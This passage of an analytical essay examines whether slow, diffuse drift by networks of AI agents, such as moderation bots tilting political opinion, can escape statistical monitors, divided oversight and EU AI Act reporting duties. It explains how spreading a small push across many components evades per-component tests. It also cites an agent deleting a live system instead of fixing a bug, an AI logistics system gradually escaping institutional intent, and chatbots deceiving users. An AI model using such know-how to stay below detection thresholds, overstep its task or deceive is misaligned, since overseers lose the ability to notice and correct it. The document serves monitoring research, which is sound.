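Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted whether a group would find the target. Groups did better when they had both, and each increased the benefit of the other by about 27 per cent. Riedl interprets redundancy as reflecting agents aligned on the same target, and synergy as reflecting contributions that complement each other. The Plain groups had strong synergy but little alignment. A monitor that detected synergy in a network could therefore tell that the components were interacting, but not whether they were achieving anything.

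The experiment is also better evidence about measurement than about premise 1. Every prompt gave the agent the goal of helping the group reach the hidden number, so each component had the group's goal from the start. The prompts did not specify how to divide the work.

### What the measures can and cannot support

Riedl and Rosas argue that researchers should call a system's behaviour emergent only if the system carries synergistic information about outcomes relevant to its task. They complain that AI researchers use "synergy" for several different things, including interactions inside a model and the gains from combining agents, so nobody can compare or properly dispute the claims. They want researchers to report what they counted as a part, which outcome and timescale they analysed, how they defined redundancy, and what result they would have expected without interaction. Both have a stake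 in the approach, since Rosas helped to develop the underlying theory and Riedl ran the guessing experiment. But their request is reasonable, because it would make a claim that a network steers public opinion falsifiable.

This definition of emergence is too narrow to use alone for monitoring. Bots that share a proxy such as clicks can shift opinion a long way without synergy, so a monitor that looked only for emergence in this sense would miss the simplest form of drift.

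Somebody must also choose the aggregate variable before applying the practical criterion, which is the same difficulty as in premise 4. Riedl and Rosas point to recent work that partly avoids this by having a program learn the variable, searching for one with a high score. Such a program might find a pattern that means nothing to the people who run the site, or miss a politically important pattern that scores low.

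The choice of parts also matters. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues treated the internal units of a single language model as the parts and found that synergy was concentrated in its middle layers. A model that counts as one component in a network audit can therefore itself be a synergistic system.

Computation is a further limit. The full decomposition has 4 terms for two sources, 18 for three, 166 for four, 7,579 for five and more than 7 million for six. Riedl and Rosas consider it intractable from six sources on. Researchers can instead examine small subsets, as Riedl did with pairs and triplets, but a thousand bots contain 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triplets. Even a search of every pair and triplet would miss a parity pattern that involved four bots.

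Short records also cause errors. If each of ten agents can be above or below its share of the target, there are 1,024 possible combinations, and most of those that occur in a 20-round game would occur only once. Each combination would then seem to reliably determine what came next, even if the agents had guessed at random. The practical criterion avoids counting so many combinations, but for a group of ten it still subtracts ten estimates from an eleventh, and each of the eleven tends to be too high. Comparing the record with shuffled records of the same length helps because the shuffled records contain much the same error.

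A system can also show synergy without having a goal. Rosas and colleagues tested the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a fixed rule about their neighbours. Some patterns of cells hold together and travel across the grid like particles. When the aggregate variable was the types of particle present, the score was 0.58, which is clearly positive. But the cells never adapt, so the result on collective agency described earlier implies that the grid has no goal except in a trivial sense. Evidence that a system pursues a goal has to come from the tests of disturbance and adaptation.

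### When every component carries the same bias

In the opposite case to the exclusive-or example, all the components of a network share one bias, perhaps because they run on the same underlying model. The information about the bias is then redundant, so the practical criterion is likely to give a strongly negative score. Yet an auditor can easily detect this bias, because testing any one component reveals it in all of them.

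Suppose each bot promotes 50.5 per cent of one party's posts and 49.5 per cent of the other's. In a test with equal numbers of posts from both parties, each decision provides about 0.00007 bits of information about which party wrote the post. This evidence accumulates as the test goes on, whereas even a million settings of one bot in the exclusive-or example would provide none. The developer could run the test before deployment, without access to the rest of the network.

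Many of the outcomes that worry Critch may depend more on redundancy, where several components carry the same information, than on synergy, where the information depends on all of them together. Riedl and Rosas associate redundancy with robustness and synergy with fragility, because losing one source can destroy synergistic information. In the parity example, resetting one component at random would erase the pattern completely. When Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues disabled the most synergistic units in a language model, its performance on complex tasks fell disproportionately. The processes Critch describes survive the replacement of any participant, so they probably rely at least partly on something that many participants share.

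If so, testing single components is more useful than the exclusive-or example suggests. The tester would still have to think to check for a political tilt, and would need to examine enough decisions to distinguish 50.5 per cent from 50 per cent.

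## When small steps stay below a statistical threshold

The number of decisions a tester needs to detect a bias depends on the size of the bias relative to ordinary variation and on which records the tester can combine. Premises 2 and 3, about small steps and monitors that test single components, raise the same problem for a whole network.

In a hypothetical network of 1,000 moderation bots, each bot logs a daily number, its tilt, for how far it favoured one party's posts over the other's. At first, each bot's tilt averages zero with a standard deviation of 1, so it is usually within about one unit of zero. Then every bot's average tilt rises to 0.02 and stays there.

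### False alarms and missed detections

A monitor can raise a false alarm or miss a change. A higher threshold makes false alarms rarer but missed changes more common. In *Beyond boundaries*, a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024) call this trade-off the essence of the problem.

Suppose the monitor raises an alarm whenever a bot's tilt is more than three standard deviations above zero. If daily variation follows a normal distribution, a single bot will trigger a false alarm about once every 740 days. A network of 1,000 bots will trigger 1.35 a day, or nearly 500 a year, and the people investigating them will soon want a higher threshold. The operator would have to raise it to about 4.5 standard deviations to get only one false alarm a year from the whole network.

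The threshold has to rise as the network grows, though slowly, because the largest of *n* readings of pure noise is typically about √(2 ln *n*) standard deviations above average. That is 3.7 for a thousand readings and 5.3 for a million. Donoho and Jin (2004) use this result in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*.

An operator can also limit the proportion of alarms that are false, rather than the number of false alarms. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026) surveys methods for doing this, which suit networks whose components change at different times and need separate repairs. These methods would not help much here, because no single bot has changed enough to stand out. After the shift, three-standard-deviation alarms rise only from 1.35 to 1.44 a day.

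### One bot and a thousand bots

A threshold on daily readings is the oldest kind of statistical monitoring. Walter Shewhart proposed it for factories in the 1920s. Halme and Koivunen point out that it is slow to detect small changes because it ignores every reading except the latest.

Averaging over time makes smaller shifts detectable, because the average of *T* independent daily readings has a standard error, or typical chance error, of 1/√*T*. For one bot, a shift of 0.02 equals three standard errors when 0.02 × √*T* = 3, so *T* is 22,500 days, or about 62 years.

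The average tilt of all 1,000 bots varies much less from day to day, because independent ups and downs mostly cancel. Its standard deviation is 1/√1,000, or about 0.032, so the same shift of 0.02 reaches three standard errors after about 23 days. Combining records this way is called *pooling*. If the components are independent, pooling divides the time needed to detect a shift by the number of components.

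Both figures assume that the monitor tests once and knows when the shift began. If the true shift is exactly three standard errors, the measured average will fall below that threshold about half the time, so the pooled test would need about 46 days to detect the shift with 90 per cent probability.

Pooling alarms reveals a shift much more slowly than pooling the readings themselves. Donoho and Jin retell a story by the statistician John Tukey about a young psychologist who is proud that 11 of 250 tests were significant at the 5 per cent level, until a senior colleague explains that chance alone would produce 12.5. Tukey's remedy was to test whether the number of significant results is itself surprising. An operator could do the same with alarms, but counting the three-standard-deviation alarms from all 1,000 bots would take about four years to reveal the shift. The 23-day test is faster because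 it uses the full readings, while an alarm records only whether a reading passed the threshold.

### Noise that the components share

Bots on the same site react to the same news, so their tilts will tend to rise and fall together. Even a slight tendency matters, as it did for shared biases. If every pair of bots has a correlation of 0.01, the variance of the pooled average is

(1 + 999 × 0.01) / 1,000 ≈ 0.011,

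which is eleven times its value for independent bots. Pooling then needs about 247 days instead of 23. Somebody who compared only two of the bots would need about 90,000 days of records to establish that the correlation existed.

More bots would hardly help. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources provides only as much information as a smaller number of independent ones. With a correlation of 0.01, the 1,000 bots provide as much information as about 91 independent bots, and adding more could never raise that number above 100. The pooled test would therefore take at least 225 days, however many bots were included.

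This calculation still assumes that the shared noise starts afresh each day. But a news story can affect the bots for weeks, so successive days partly repeat the same information. If nine-tenths of the shared noise carries over from one day to the next, the pooled test needs about 4,300 days, or nearly 12 years.

If the shared noise never fades, waiting may not help. Suppose the bots' common level takes a random step of about 0.01 each day, and the steps accumulate. A single rise of 0.02 then looks like a few days of ordinary movement. Later readings add almost no information about the rise, because by then the level has also moved for other reasons. Even for someone who knew the exact date of the shift and kept records forever, the rise would stand out by only about 0.8 standard errors.

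### Adding up the evidence

In practice nobody tells the monitor when a shift began. E. S. Page proposed a solution in 1954, the cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM. The monitor keeps a running total of evidence, and each day it adds a score,

score = ln(probability of today's reading after the shift / probability of it before the shift).

Whenever the total falls below zero, the monitor resets it to zero, so a long quiet period cannot offset a later change. The monitor raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold.

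For the pooled average of independent bots, the score is 20 × (today's average − 0.01). Before the shift, the pooled average is typically zero, so the score averages −0.2 and the total stays near its minimum. After the shift, the score averages +0.2 and the total climbs.

The average score after the change is the information gained per observation, measured in nats, which are like bits but use natural logarithms. For a shift of size *μ* in readings with standard deviation *σ*, the information is *I* = *μ*²/(2*σ*²). If γ is the permitted average time between false alarms, the detection delay is approximately

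delay ≈ ln(γ) / *I*.

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) explains the formula as the evidence required divided by the evidence gained per observation. To limit false alarms to one in every γ observations, a detector must collect ln(γ) nats of evidence before raising an alarm, and each observation after the change supplies *I* nats on average.

If the operator of the bots accepts one false alarm in ten years, or 3,650 days, the delay is about 41 days, which is ln(3,650), or 8.2, divided by the information of 0.2 nats a day. A correlation of 0.01 between the bots reduces the information to 0.018 nats a day and raises the delay to about 450 days. The formula is a first approximation and overestimates the delays here. They would be nearer 28 and 180 days if the operator tuned the threshold to give exactly one false alarm in ten years.

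*Sequential change-point detection* (2022) explains that raising the threshold increases the time between false alarms exponentially but the detection delay only linearly. For the independent bots, going from one false alarm every ten years to one every hundred years adds less than 12 days to the delay.

Pooling data across bots matters much more. A single bot supplies only 0.0002 nats a day. A cumulative-sum test on one bot, tuned to the same ten years between false alarms, would raise an alarm about every five years after the shift, so an alarm would be weak evidence that the shift had happened. For comparison, *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* estimates about 3.5 nats for each token (a word or part of a word) when a language model starts to make things up. An abrupt failure like that can be detected within a few observations.

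Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, proved that no test can do substantially better than Page's when false alarms have to be very rare. He judged each test by its worst case, with the least favourable date for the change and the least favourable readings before it. George Moustakides showed in 1986 that, by this standard, no test does better than Page's at any permitted rate of false alarms. A more sophisticated program reading the same independent records would therefore face the same limit.

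These guarantees depend on setting the monitor for the right size of shift. An operator who expects a shift of 0.1 would use scores that turn positive only above 0.05. A real shift of 0.02 would leave the average score negative, so the total would keep returning to zero. The operator therefore has to decide beforehand how small a shift is worth catching.

The results also depend on evidence continuing to arrive. Bartroff and Tartakovsky report that Tze Leung Lai extended Lorden's limit in 1998 to readings that depend on one another, provided the evidence per observation settles at a positive level. A single small shift hidden in shared noise that keeps drifting does not meet that condition, because the whole future record contains only limited evidence about the shift.

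### Moving and fixed baselines

The bots' behaviour shifts once, but the effect on users can keep growing. Suppose the constant tilt moves opinion by 0.01 points a day on the 100-point political scale from the earlier example, where the daily standard deviation is 1 point. After 1,000 days, opinion has moved by 10 points.

A monitor that compares each day with the average of the previous 30 days would barely register a drift in opinion of 0.01 points a day. The middle of those 30 days is 15.5 days ago, so the baseline lags behind current opinion by 15.5 × 0.01, or about 0.16 points. The gap is the same on day 1,000 as on day 100. Because of it, an alarm set at three standard deviations would go off about once in 450 days instead of once in 740, and an operator would probably attribute the extra alarms to chance.

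A longer window changes the result considerably. The average of the previous 365 days would lag by about 1.8 points, and after the first year roughly one reading in eight would pass the threshold. The moving baseline also doesn't erase the evidence. If the monitor added up the small daily gaps instead of testing each one separately and discarding it, the total would grow steadily, which would in effect restore a fixed baseline.

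After 300 days, the drift itself reaches three standard deviations from a baseline fixed at the start. A test for a steady trend, using the whole record, would reach three standard errors in about 65 days.

Mei (2006), in *Sequential change-point detection when unknown parameters are present in the pre-change distribution*, observed that most research on detecting changes takes the behaviour before the change as given. In practice, an operator has to estimate this baseline from a limited period, and the estimate has its own error. For the pooled tilt of independent bots, estimating the baseline from a full year raises the detection time only from 23 to 24 days, but estimating it from 30 days raises the detection time to 90 days. With fewer than 23 days of earlier records, the shift never reaches three standard errors, however long the monitor runs afterwards.

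A fixed baseline also flags harmless changes, a problem NIDES avoided by updating its profiles. Suppose average opinion moves 0.1 points a day in a random direction for reasons unrelated to the bots. After 1,000 days, this alone would typically leave it about 3 points from where it started. The bots' steady push would eventually stand out, because its effect grows in proportion to time while random wandering grows only with the square root of time. But the push would take about 900 days to exceed three times the typical wandering, and by then it would have moved opinion by 9 points.

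An operator who gets tired of harmless alarms can reset the baseline to the current level, but this also accepts any drift so far as normal. If the operator never resets it, they will spend more and more time explaining old changes. The length of the window determines the balance between these problems, and no length avoids both.

### When the components do not all move together

The pooled average works well because every bot has tilted the same way. If half had instead shifted by +0.02 and half by −0.02, perhaps because the bots serving each party's supporters were pushing the two groups further apart, the average tilt would stay at zero, so it would miss the change. An average would also miss a synergistic pattern such as exclusive-or, in which no bot's own average changes.

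The operator could still find the opposite tilts by squaring each bot's average, so that movements in either direction count. If the bots are independent and the operator knows where each one started, this reaches three standard errors after about 335 days, which is longer than it would take if the operator knew the directions. Halme and Koivunen describe a similar effect. When the operator doesn't know how far each component has shifted, the minimum delay includes a term that grows in proportion to the number of components.

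Detection is hard in a different way when only a few components have changed, each by a small amount. Donoho and Jin give the example of a biological attack in its early stages, when a few places report slightly raised levels of a symptom but no single place looks alarming. If only 16 of the 1,000 bots have shifted by 0.02, the other 984 dilute the average so much that it would take about 90,000 days to reveal the change. Testing a single affected bot would take a quarter of that time, but nobody knows which bots are affected.

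For such cases statisticians have worked out a *detection boundary*. Suppose that *n*^(1−β) of *n* components are affected, with β between ½ and 1, so that a larger β means fewer of them. Suppose also that each affected component's test result has shifted by √(2*r* ln *n*) standard errors. As *n* grows, a suitable test can separate this case from pure noise if *r* is greater than

- β − ½, when β is between ½ and ¾,
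- (1 − √(1 − β))², when β is between ¾ and 1.

If *r* is smaller, the two error probabilities of even the best test add up to nearly 1, so it does no better than guessing without the data. *Statistical Limits of Sparse Mixture Detection* (2021) credits the boundary to Yuri Ingster and then, independently, to Jin. Cai and Wu's *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures* (2012) derives a general version that does not require the bell curve.

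A bot's accumulated shift, measured in standard errors, grows with the square root of time, so a shift of 0.02 that is undetectable this year may be detectable later. The formula gives these figures for 1,000 independent bots with known baselines.

| Bots affected | Shift at the boundary, in standard errors | Time for a shift of 0.02 to get there |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.2 | 9 years |
| 6 | 1.8 | 23 years |
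| 2 | 2.5 | 44 years |

The boundary is exact only for an unlimited number of components. With 1,000 components, a test would be reliable only if the effect were clearly above the boundary, so the actual times would be longer.

The choice of test matters only above the boundary, because no software can detect the change below it. The best possible test, the likelihood-ratio test, requires the operator to know how many bots have changed and by how much. Donoho and Jin showed that higher criticism, a method they developed from an idea of Tukey's, succeeds wherever that test would, without requiring either number. It counts how many results pass a given level, compares the count with what chance would produce, and repeats this at many levels to find the most surprising excess. For example, suppose 16 of 1,000 bots have each accumulated a shift of two standard errors. About four of the 1,000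 would then be more than three standard errors above zero, compared with one or two by chance alone. The excess is weak evidence of a change, though the operator couldn't tell which of the four bots had changed.

*Higher-criticism for sparse multi-stream change-point detection* (2024) extends the method to continuous monitoring of many streams. In simulations with 100 streams, Halme and Koivunen found that which test detected a change soonest depended on whether the change affected one stream or all of them, even though they held the total information constant. An operator who doesn't know how widely an effect has spread may therefore need to run more than one test.

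### Dividing the same push among more components

Despite the long times in the table, confining a large effect to a few components would make those components easier to detect, because each would have to shift more. If the outcome depends on the sum of the tilts, 1,000 bots that each shift by 0.02 add 1,000 × 0.02 = 20 units a day. Sixteen bots would each have to shift by 1.25 to supply the same push, and a test of any one of them would reach three standard errors in about six days.

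The pooled average would still take 23 days to detect the push, because it depends only on the total. Spreading the push over all 1,000 bots therefore defeats the quick test of individual bots but does not delay the pooled test. The pooled test is less reliable in a network where a few components have far more influence than the rest. If 16 bots choose the front page, for example, a weak tilt in them could matter a great deal, but an average that weights every bot equally would hide it.

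Detection also takes longer in a larger network. If the same 20 units a day came from 100,000 independent bots, detecting the push by pooling would take 2,250 days, because the sum of so many tilts varies more from day to day. Relative to that variation, the push would be only a tenth as large as before. If it still kept moving users' opinions, monitors would do better to measure those opinions directly against a fixed baseline.

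So premise 2 can be true of a network whose effect is still detectable. Spreading a shift over many components hides it from a monitor that tests them one at a time, so the argument needs premise 3. Operators can avoid testing components separately if somebody can combine the records, and they can keep a baseline long enough to be useful. Shared noise is harder to deal with, because its causes lie partly outside the network and a longer record may not remove it.

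## Who is responsible for noticing

To run the pooled test of the moderation bots, someone must be able to read every bot's records, have kept a baseline from before the shift and have thought to look at politics. Premises 3 and 4 amount to the claim that nobody is in this position. Whether that is true depends on how companies, regulators and the public divide the work of monitoring.

### Four places where the shift could appear

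If the bots move users' average opinion by a hundredth of a point a day, as in the earlier example, four groups of people might see some sign of it.

| Who looks | What they examine | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Developers, before release | One model or bot, on test cases | The other bots, and users' behaviour over time |
| The social media company | Its own bots' records, often divided among teams | Effects that no team has a target for |
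| A regulator | One company or product, against a legal duty | Lawful changes, and effects that several companies cause together |
| Keepers of public incident databases | One reported event | Changes that nobody experiences as an event |

Developers could find a tilt that all the bots share, but they rarely know what else a customer will run alongside their product. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) calls this gap between testing and real use the central problem for detecting AI that has escaped human control. It cites a December 2025 incident in which a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business was given a routine bug to fix but instead deleted and rebuilt the live system, causing a 13-hour outage. A slow shift in opinion, unlike an outage, has no single moment when people would notice it.

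The company that runs the bots has the best data, but its tools may summarise the condition of each bot and miss their combined effect. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026), a specification for how agents report their state, includes a sample dashboard for a person supervising twelve agents. Each row gives one agent's health, its current task and the time since its last signal, with the agents that most need attention at the top. The dashboard's totals are counts of agents. If all twelve were running well and pushing opinion the same way, the supervisor would see that they were healthy but not what they were doing to opinion together.

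Regulators mostly hear about breakdowns. According to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*, EU financial companies already report major computer incidents under a separate law, and must file an extra report for an incident involving AI only if it affects fundamental rights.

Large social networks are an exception. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, but not smaller ones, to assess at least once a year the risks their services pose to elections and public debate. This duty covers the whole service, so premise 4 is weaker for the largest sites. But the company carries out the assessment itself, and the law does not require it to track average opinion against a fixed starting point.

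### Three teams with normal dashboards

Dividing monitoring between teams can hide a problem even inside one company. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) describes a company with 45 customer-support agents, split equally between general questions, technical faults and billing. A different team monitors each group, and each team uses its own system.

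Some customers have a problem that is both technical and financial, such as a service that has stopped working but still appears on the bill. The general agent passes the case to a technical agent, who finds a billing error and passes it to billing. The billing agent finds that the service needs to be restored first and sends the case back. After the repair, the case returns to billing for a refund, which makes five steps for one customer.

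None of the three teams sees anything unusual. General support passes 13 per cent of its cases to the technical group instead of the usual 12, the technical group refers 19 per cent to senior specialists instead of 18, and billing's figures are close to normal. Meanwhile, 8,100 of the week's 45,000 contacts are going round in this loop, at a supposed cost of $1.84 million a year.

These figures are illustrative, not measured. Nguyen and colleagues label the case a scenario and the combined view of all three groups hypothetical, and they used generative AI to draft their list of threats, which an expert then reviewed. The figures also contradict one another. Every case in the loop begins when general support passes it to the technical group, but even if all 45,000 contacts started at general support, 13 per cent of them would be only 5,850. The percentages for the technical and billing groups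 also each add up to 100 without counting the cases those two groups send each other, although such cases make up most of the loop.

The example is therefore not evidence of how often this happens, but the problem is real and can occur when the numbers are consistent. Suppose the technical and billing groups each send the other 100 cases a week. Those transfers could involve 200 customers who each moved once, or 20 customers who each moved ten times. Each team would count 100 transfers either way, and only somebody who sorted the transfers by customer could tell the difference.

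This case is much easier to fix than that of the moderation bots, because one company owns all the records and a manager could find the loop by counting how many times each customer was transferred. The customers also know that they keep getting transferred, and some will complain, whereas users whose opinions have moved by a hundredth of a point have no noticeable change to complain about. If the three groups of agents belonged to different companies, those companies would also have to agree to share their records before anyone could join them.

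### What the EU AI Act requires companies to report

A law could make somebody responsible for noticing. The EU's AI Act contains two duties to report serious incidents, which apply to different companies.

Article 73 applies to the providers of high-risk AI systems, meaning companies that put such a system on the market or into service under their own name. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* lists the outcomes that count as serious:

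- death or serious harm to somebody's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate the models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Foo (2025), in *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply*, describes these as very advanced models that could significantly affect public health, safety, fundamental rights or society.

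Regulation applies to a system or a model. A company that sold a whole network of agents as one product might count as the provider of one system. But a network that forms when several companies' agents start to interact has no provider, so nobody has a duty to report on it as a whole.

The moderation bots would probably fall outside Article 73. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems intended to influence elections or voting, but nobody intends the bots to do this. Even the provider of a high-risk system has to report an incident only after finding a causal link between the two, or a reasonable likelihood of one. If 1,000 systems each contributed a thousandth of the harm, perhaps no provider could establish such a link. The deadlines, two to fifteen days according to the law firm Jones Walker, also depend on the provider having become aware of the incident on a particular date.

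Other parts of the Act come closer to covering slow, widespread harm. Article 73 also applies to a "widespread infringement" (Freshfields, *EU AI Act unpacked 30*), which the Act defines as an unlawful act that harms the collective interests of people in several member states. This could include a small harm to very many people, but only if somebody has broken the law. Article 55 requires providers of systemic-risk models to assess the risks from the use of their models, whether or not an incident has occurred. If all the bots ran on one such model and shared its bias, the provider would arguably have had to look for that bias. Article 55 would not apply if the bots ran on many small models.

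Slow harm from many small systems would therefore probably trigger no duty to report under the AI Act until it led to one of the listed outcomes and somebody traced that outcome to a particular system or model. Article 73 may also apply to few systems for now. Jones Walker says it takes effect in August 2026, but an amending law has since postponed the duties on high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

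### How people get used to drift

Someone with the right records may still stop treating a deviation as a warning. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the *normalisation of deviance* in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the US space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing all seven people on board.

The shuttle's two booster rockets were built in segments, and a pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint against hot gas. The designers had not expected the gas to damage the rings. After the shuttle's second flight, in 1981, engineers found that gas had eaten about 1.3 millimetres into a ring roughly 7 millimetres thick. Their tests showed that a ring could lose more than this and still seal, and each joint had a second ring as a backup, so they concluded that the erosion was an acceptable risk.

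This judgement changed what counted as normal. Engineers now compared new erosion with earlier erosion and their test results, instead of with the original expectation of no damage. In January 1985, on the coldest launch up to then, gas blew past a main ring. A few months later, gas burned through a main ring in another type of joint and damaged the backup ring behind it. NASA placed a formal constraint on further launches, then waived it for every later flight.

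Vaughan argues that nobody had to break the rules for this to happen. Each decision was a small step from the one before, and each safe return seemed to confirm it, so the standard for acceptable damage kept shifting to match recent flights.

The night before the space shuttle Challenger's last launch, with freezing weather forecast, engineers at the company that made the boosters argued for a delay. The managers who overruled them looked at temperatures only for flights with damage, some of which had been warm. The presidential commission that investigated the accident compared all the flights, using records that already existed before the launch. It found damage on all four flights with joints colder than about 18°C, but on only three of the 20 warmer ones. If temperature had made no difference, there would have been only about a 1 in 300 chance that the four coldest flights were all among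 the seven damaged ones.

Challenger only partly supports the argument about networks, because the problem was in one known part, the rings, which engineers were inspecting after flights. The case does show that experts can adjust a threshold to fit the damage they keep seeing.

In *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997), the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen explained why such adjustments tend to go in one direction. He pictured an organisation's daily work as moving within three boundaries. The organisation loses too much money if it crosses the first, overloads its staff if it crosses the second, and has accidents if it crosses the third. Managers press for lower costs and staff look for easier ways of working, so the work gradually moves towards the safety boundary. People quickly notice the savings in money and effort but seldom notice the shrinking safety margin, because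 backup protections usually prevent a single lapse from causing harm.

One of Rasmussen's examples was the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized near the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987 after sailing with its bow doors open. Different people had decided on the ship's design, the harbour, the cargo, the timetable and the crew's work. Each was trying to run their own part efficiently, and none could see how their decisions combined with the others'. The accident is closer to diffuse optimisation than Challenger is, because the danger came from the combination of decisions.

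The operator of 1,000 bots would face similar pressures. Storing old logs costs money and investigating false alarms takes time, so the operator would be tempted to delete records sooner and raise alarm thresholds. The budget would show the savings but not the lost ability to detect a slow shift. Bollinger and colleagues also conclude that as agents prove useful, the people overseeing them review their work less critically and gradually hand over decisions they never meant to give up. They base this on interviews and earlier research, not on measurements of how closely people check.

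### Signals outside the laboratories

If the people closest to a system become used to its behaviour, someone further away might still see the change. Bollinger and colleagues examined whether investigators could detect a loss of control over AI through open-source intelligence, which uses information available without secret access. They reviewed research from several fields and interviewed 14 specialists, including investigators and AI safety researchers.

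One of their two scenarios involves an agent that escapes from its developer. The other, which they call institutional compromise, is more relevant here. An institution gives an AI system a legitimate job, and the system gradually moves away from what the institution wants. In their invented example, a defence ministry's logistics system pursues efficiency for six months, until the armed forces depend on supply arrangements that nobody can quickly undo.

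Outsiders might notice that a ministry is buying from fewer suppliers, that its spending no longer matches its stated strategy, or that contract changes keep widening a system's role. Many such records go back decades, so they could supply the fixed baseline that is missing according to premise 4. Bollinger and colleagues say that the data exists but that nobody is searching it for changes caused by AI. They rate these records as easy to obtain but of only medium value, and think outside investigators are unlikely to catch the compromise directly. The most revealing records, such as a system's internal logs, belong to the companies and institutions involved.

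The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, collected more than 183,000 chatbot conversations that users had shared online and identified 698 credible incidents of scheming-like behaviour, such as deceiving users, between October 2025 and March 2026. This method finds behaviour that is striking within a single conversation. To find a slight political bias, researchers would have to compare large numbers of conversations over time.

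The methods come from tracking hackers, spies and criminals, and Bollinger and colleagues list several ways the comparison with human actors fails. Investigators usually infer what a group wants from its ideology, finances or politics, but an AI system's goal may make no sense to them. An AI system could also act faster than human analysts can follow. The investigators' question changes from who was responsible to what they are looking at, which could be a misaligned system, interference by a person, normal behaviour in unusual conditions or a publicity stunt. Institutional compromise also involves no break-in and perhaps no distinct incident, and the victim is the institution that runs the system.

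One interviewee called the comparison "more restrictive than helpful". Bollinger and colleagues partly disagree, because people investigating a system inside an institution can at least find out its official purpose, what it has access to and what pressures its managers are under. As of June 2026, they had not tested their framework on any confirmed case.

The comparison fits diffuse optimisation even less well. The method still starts by profiling an adversary, which in both scenarios is an AI agent. If a network has no centre, no single agent fits the profile. Speed is a smaller problem because analysts would have years to find a slow shift, but they would have no event to start from.

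### Do outsiders notice anyway?

Critics of premise 4 can point out that journalists, academics and competitors often notice what official monitors miss, even though they have no duty to look. An episode on the US stock market NASDAQ is a good example, because the pattern involved many participants and no single action looked suspicious.

NASDAQ dealers quoted prices in eighths of a dollar. In a 1994 study, the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz examined 1991 quotes for 100 heavily traded shares. For 70 of them, dealers almost never used odd eighths, such as three-eighths. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, at investors' expense. Soon after newspapers reported the finding, dealers in several leading shares began to use odd eighths, and federal investigations followed.

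Christie and Schultz had measured an aggregate variable that nobody had assigned to them, and publicity was enough to change much of the behaviour quickly. This counts against premises 4 and 5. But the practice had by then gone on for about three years or more. The two economists could also obtain the dealers' quotes, whereas a social media company controls the records of its bots. Approved researchers can request data from the largest platforms under the Digital Services Act, but they have to know what to ask for.

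Noticing a problem only helps if someone acts on it. Harry Markopolos, who worked for a rival investment firm, tried to reproduce the steady returns reported by the financier Bernard Madoff and concluded they had to be fraudulent. He first took his evidence to the US financial regulator in 2000, but the fraud continued until 2008. Companies can also ignore internal warnings, as the trading firm Knight Capital did in 2012.

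It is hard to estimate how often outsiders notice these changes, because any list of examples leaves out the ones nobody noticed. Outsiders also have limited resources. One specialist interviewed by Bollinger and colleagues said that even expert teams in the more established field of detecting faked videos and images were "hanging on by a thread".

The objection rules out a general claim that nobody will notice. A more defensible version of premise 4 is that, for many aggregate variables, nobody has a duty to notice. Discovering a shift while it is still easy to correct then depends on an outsider having the data and taking an interest.

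## Trading and pricing systems: sudden crashes and slow collusion

Outsiders can watch markets more easily than social networks, because many prices are public and exchanges record every trade. Traders and shops have also used automatic programs for decades, each for a narrow job such as selling one block of shares or setting the price at one petrol station. Some of these programs failed in ways that were obvious within minutes, but in other cases sellers kept prices high for years before anybody measured it.

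### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell nearly 1,000 points in minutes and then recovered (FOW, *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*). Two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), announced a review the same day. They released preliminary findings twelve days later (SEC, 2010) and their full report at the end of September.

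The regulators traced the crash to one large sale on a day when traders were nervous. A trader wanted to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are bets on the future level of the S&P 500 share index. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the trader's program sold at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. This rule keeps a sale small relative to the market only if trading volume reflects how many real buyers there are.

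On 6 May it did not. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and quickly sold them on, often to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up holding only about 200 more than before. These resales counted as volume, so the selling program sped up. If resales doubled the volume from 10,000 contracts a minute to 20,000, for example, the program would raise its own sales from 900 to 1,800, even though there were no new buyers.

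Other programs then spread the fall from futures to shares. In his statement *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) concluded that there was "no one culprit".

CME Group, which runs the exchange where the E-mini trades, disputed the official explanation almost at once, objecting that the program had made more than half of its sales while prices were rising again. In 2017 Andrei Kirilenko and colleagues published a study of every E-mini trade that day and on the three days before. They found that the most active high-frequency traders had not changed their pattern of trading when prices fell. This suggests that their programs helped to spread the fall by working normally.

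In April 2015, nearly five years after the crash, US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London, with contributing to it. They accused him of spoofing, or placing large orders he intended to cancel. The 2010 report had not mentioned him. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016, but his plea did not settle how much his orders had contributed to the crash.

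### Knight Capital's unread warnings

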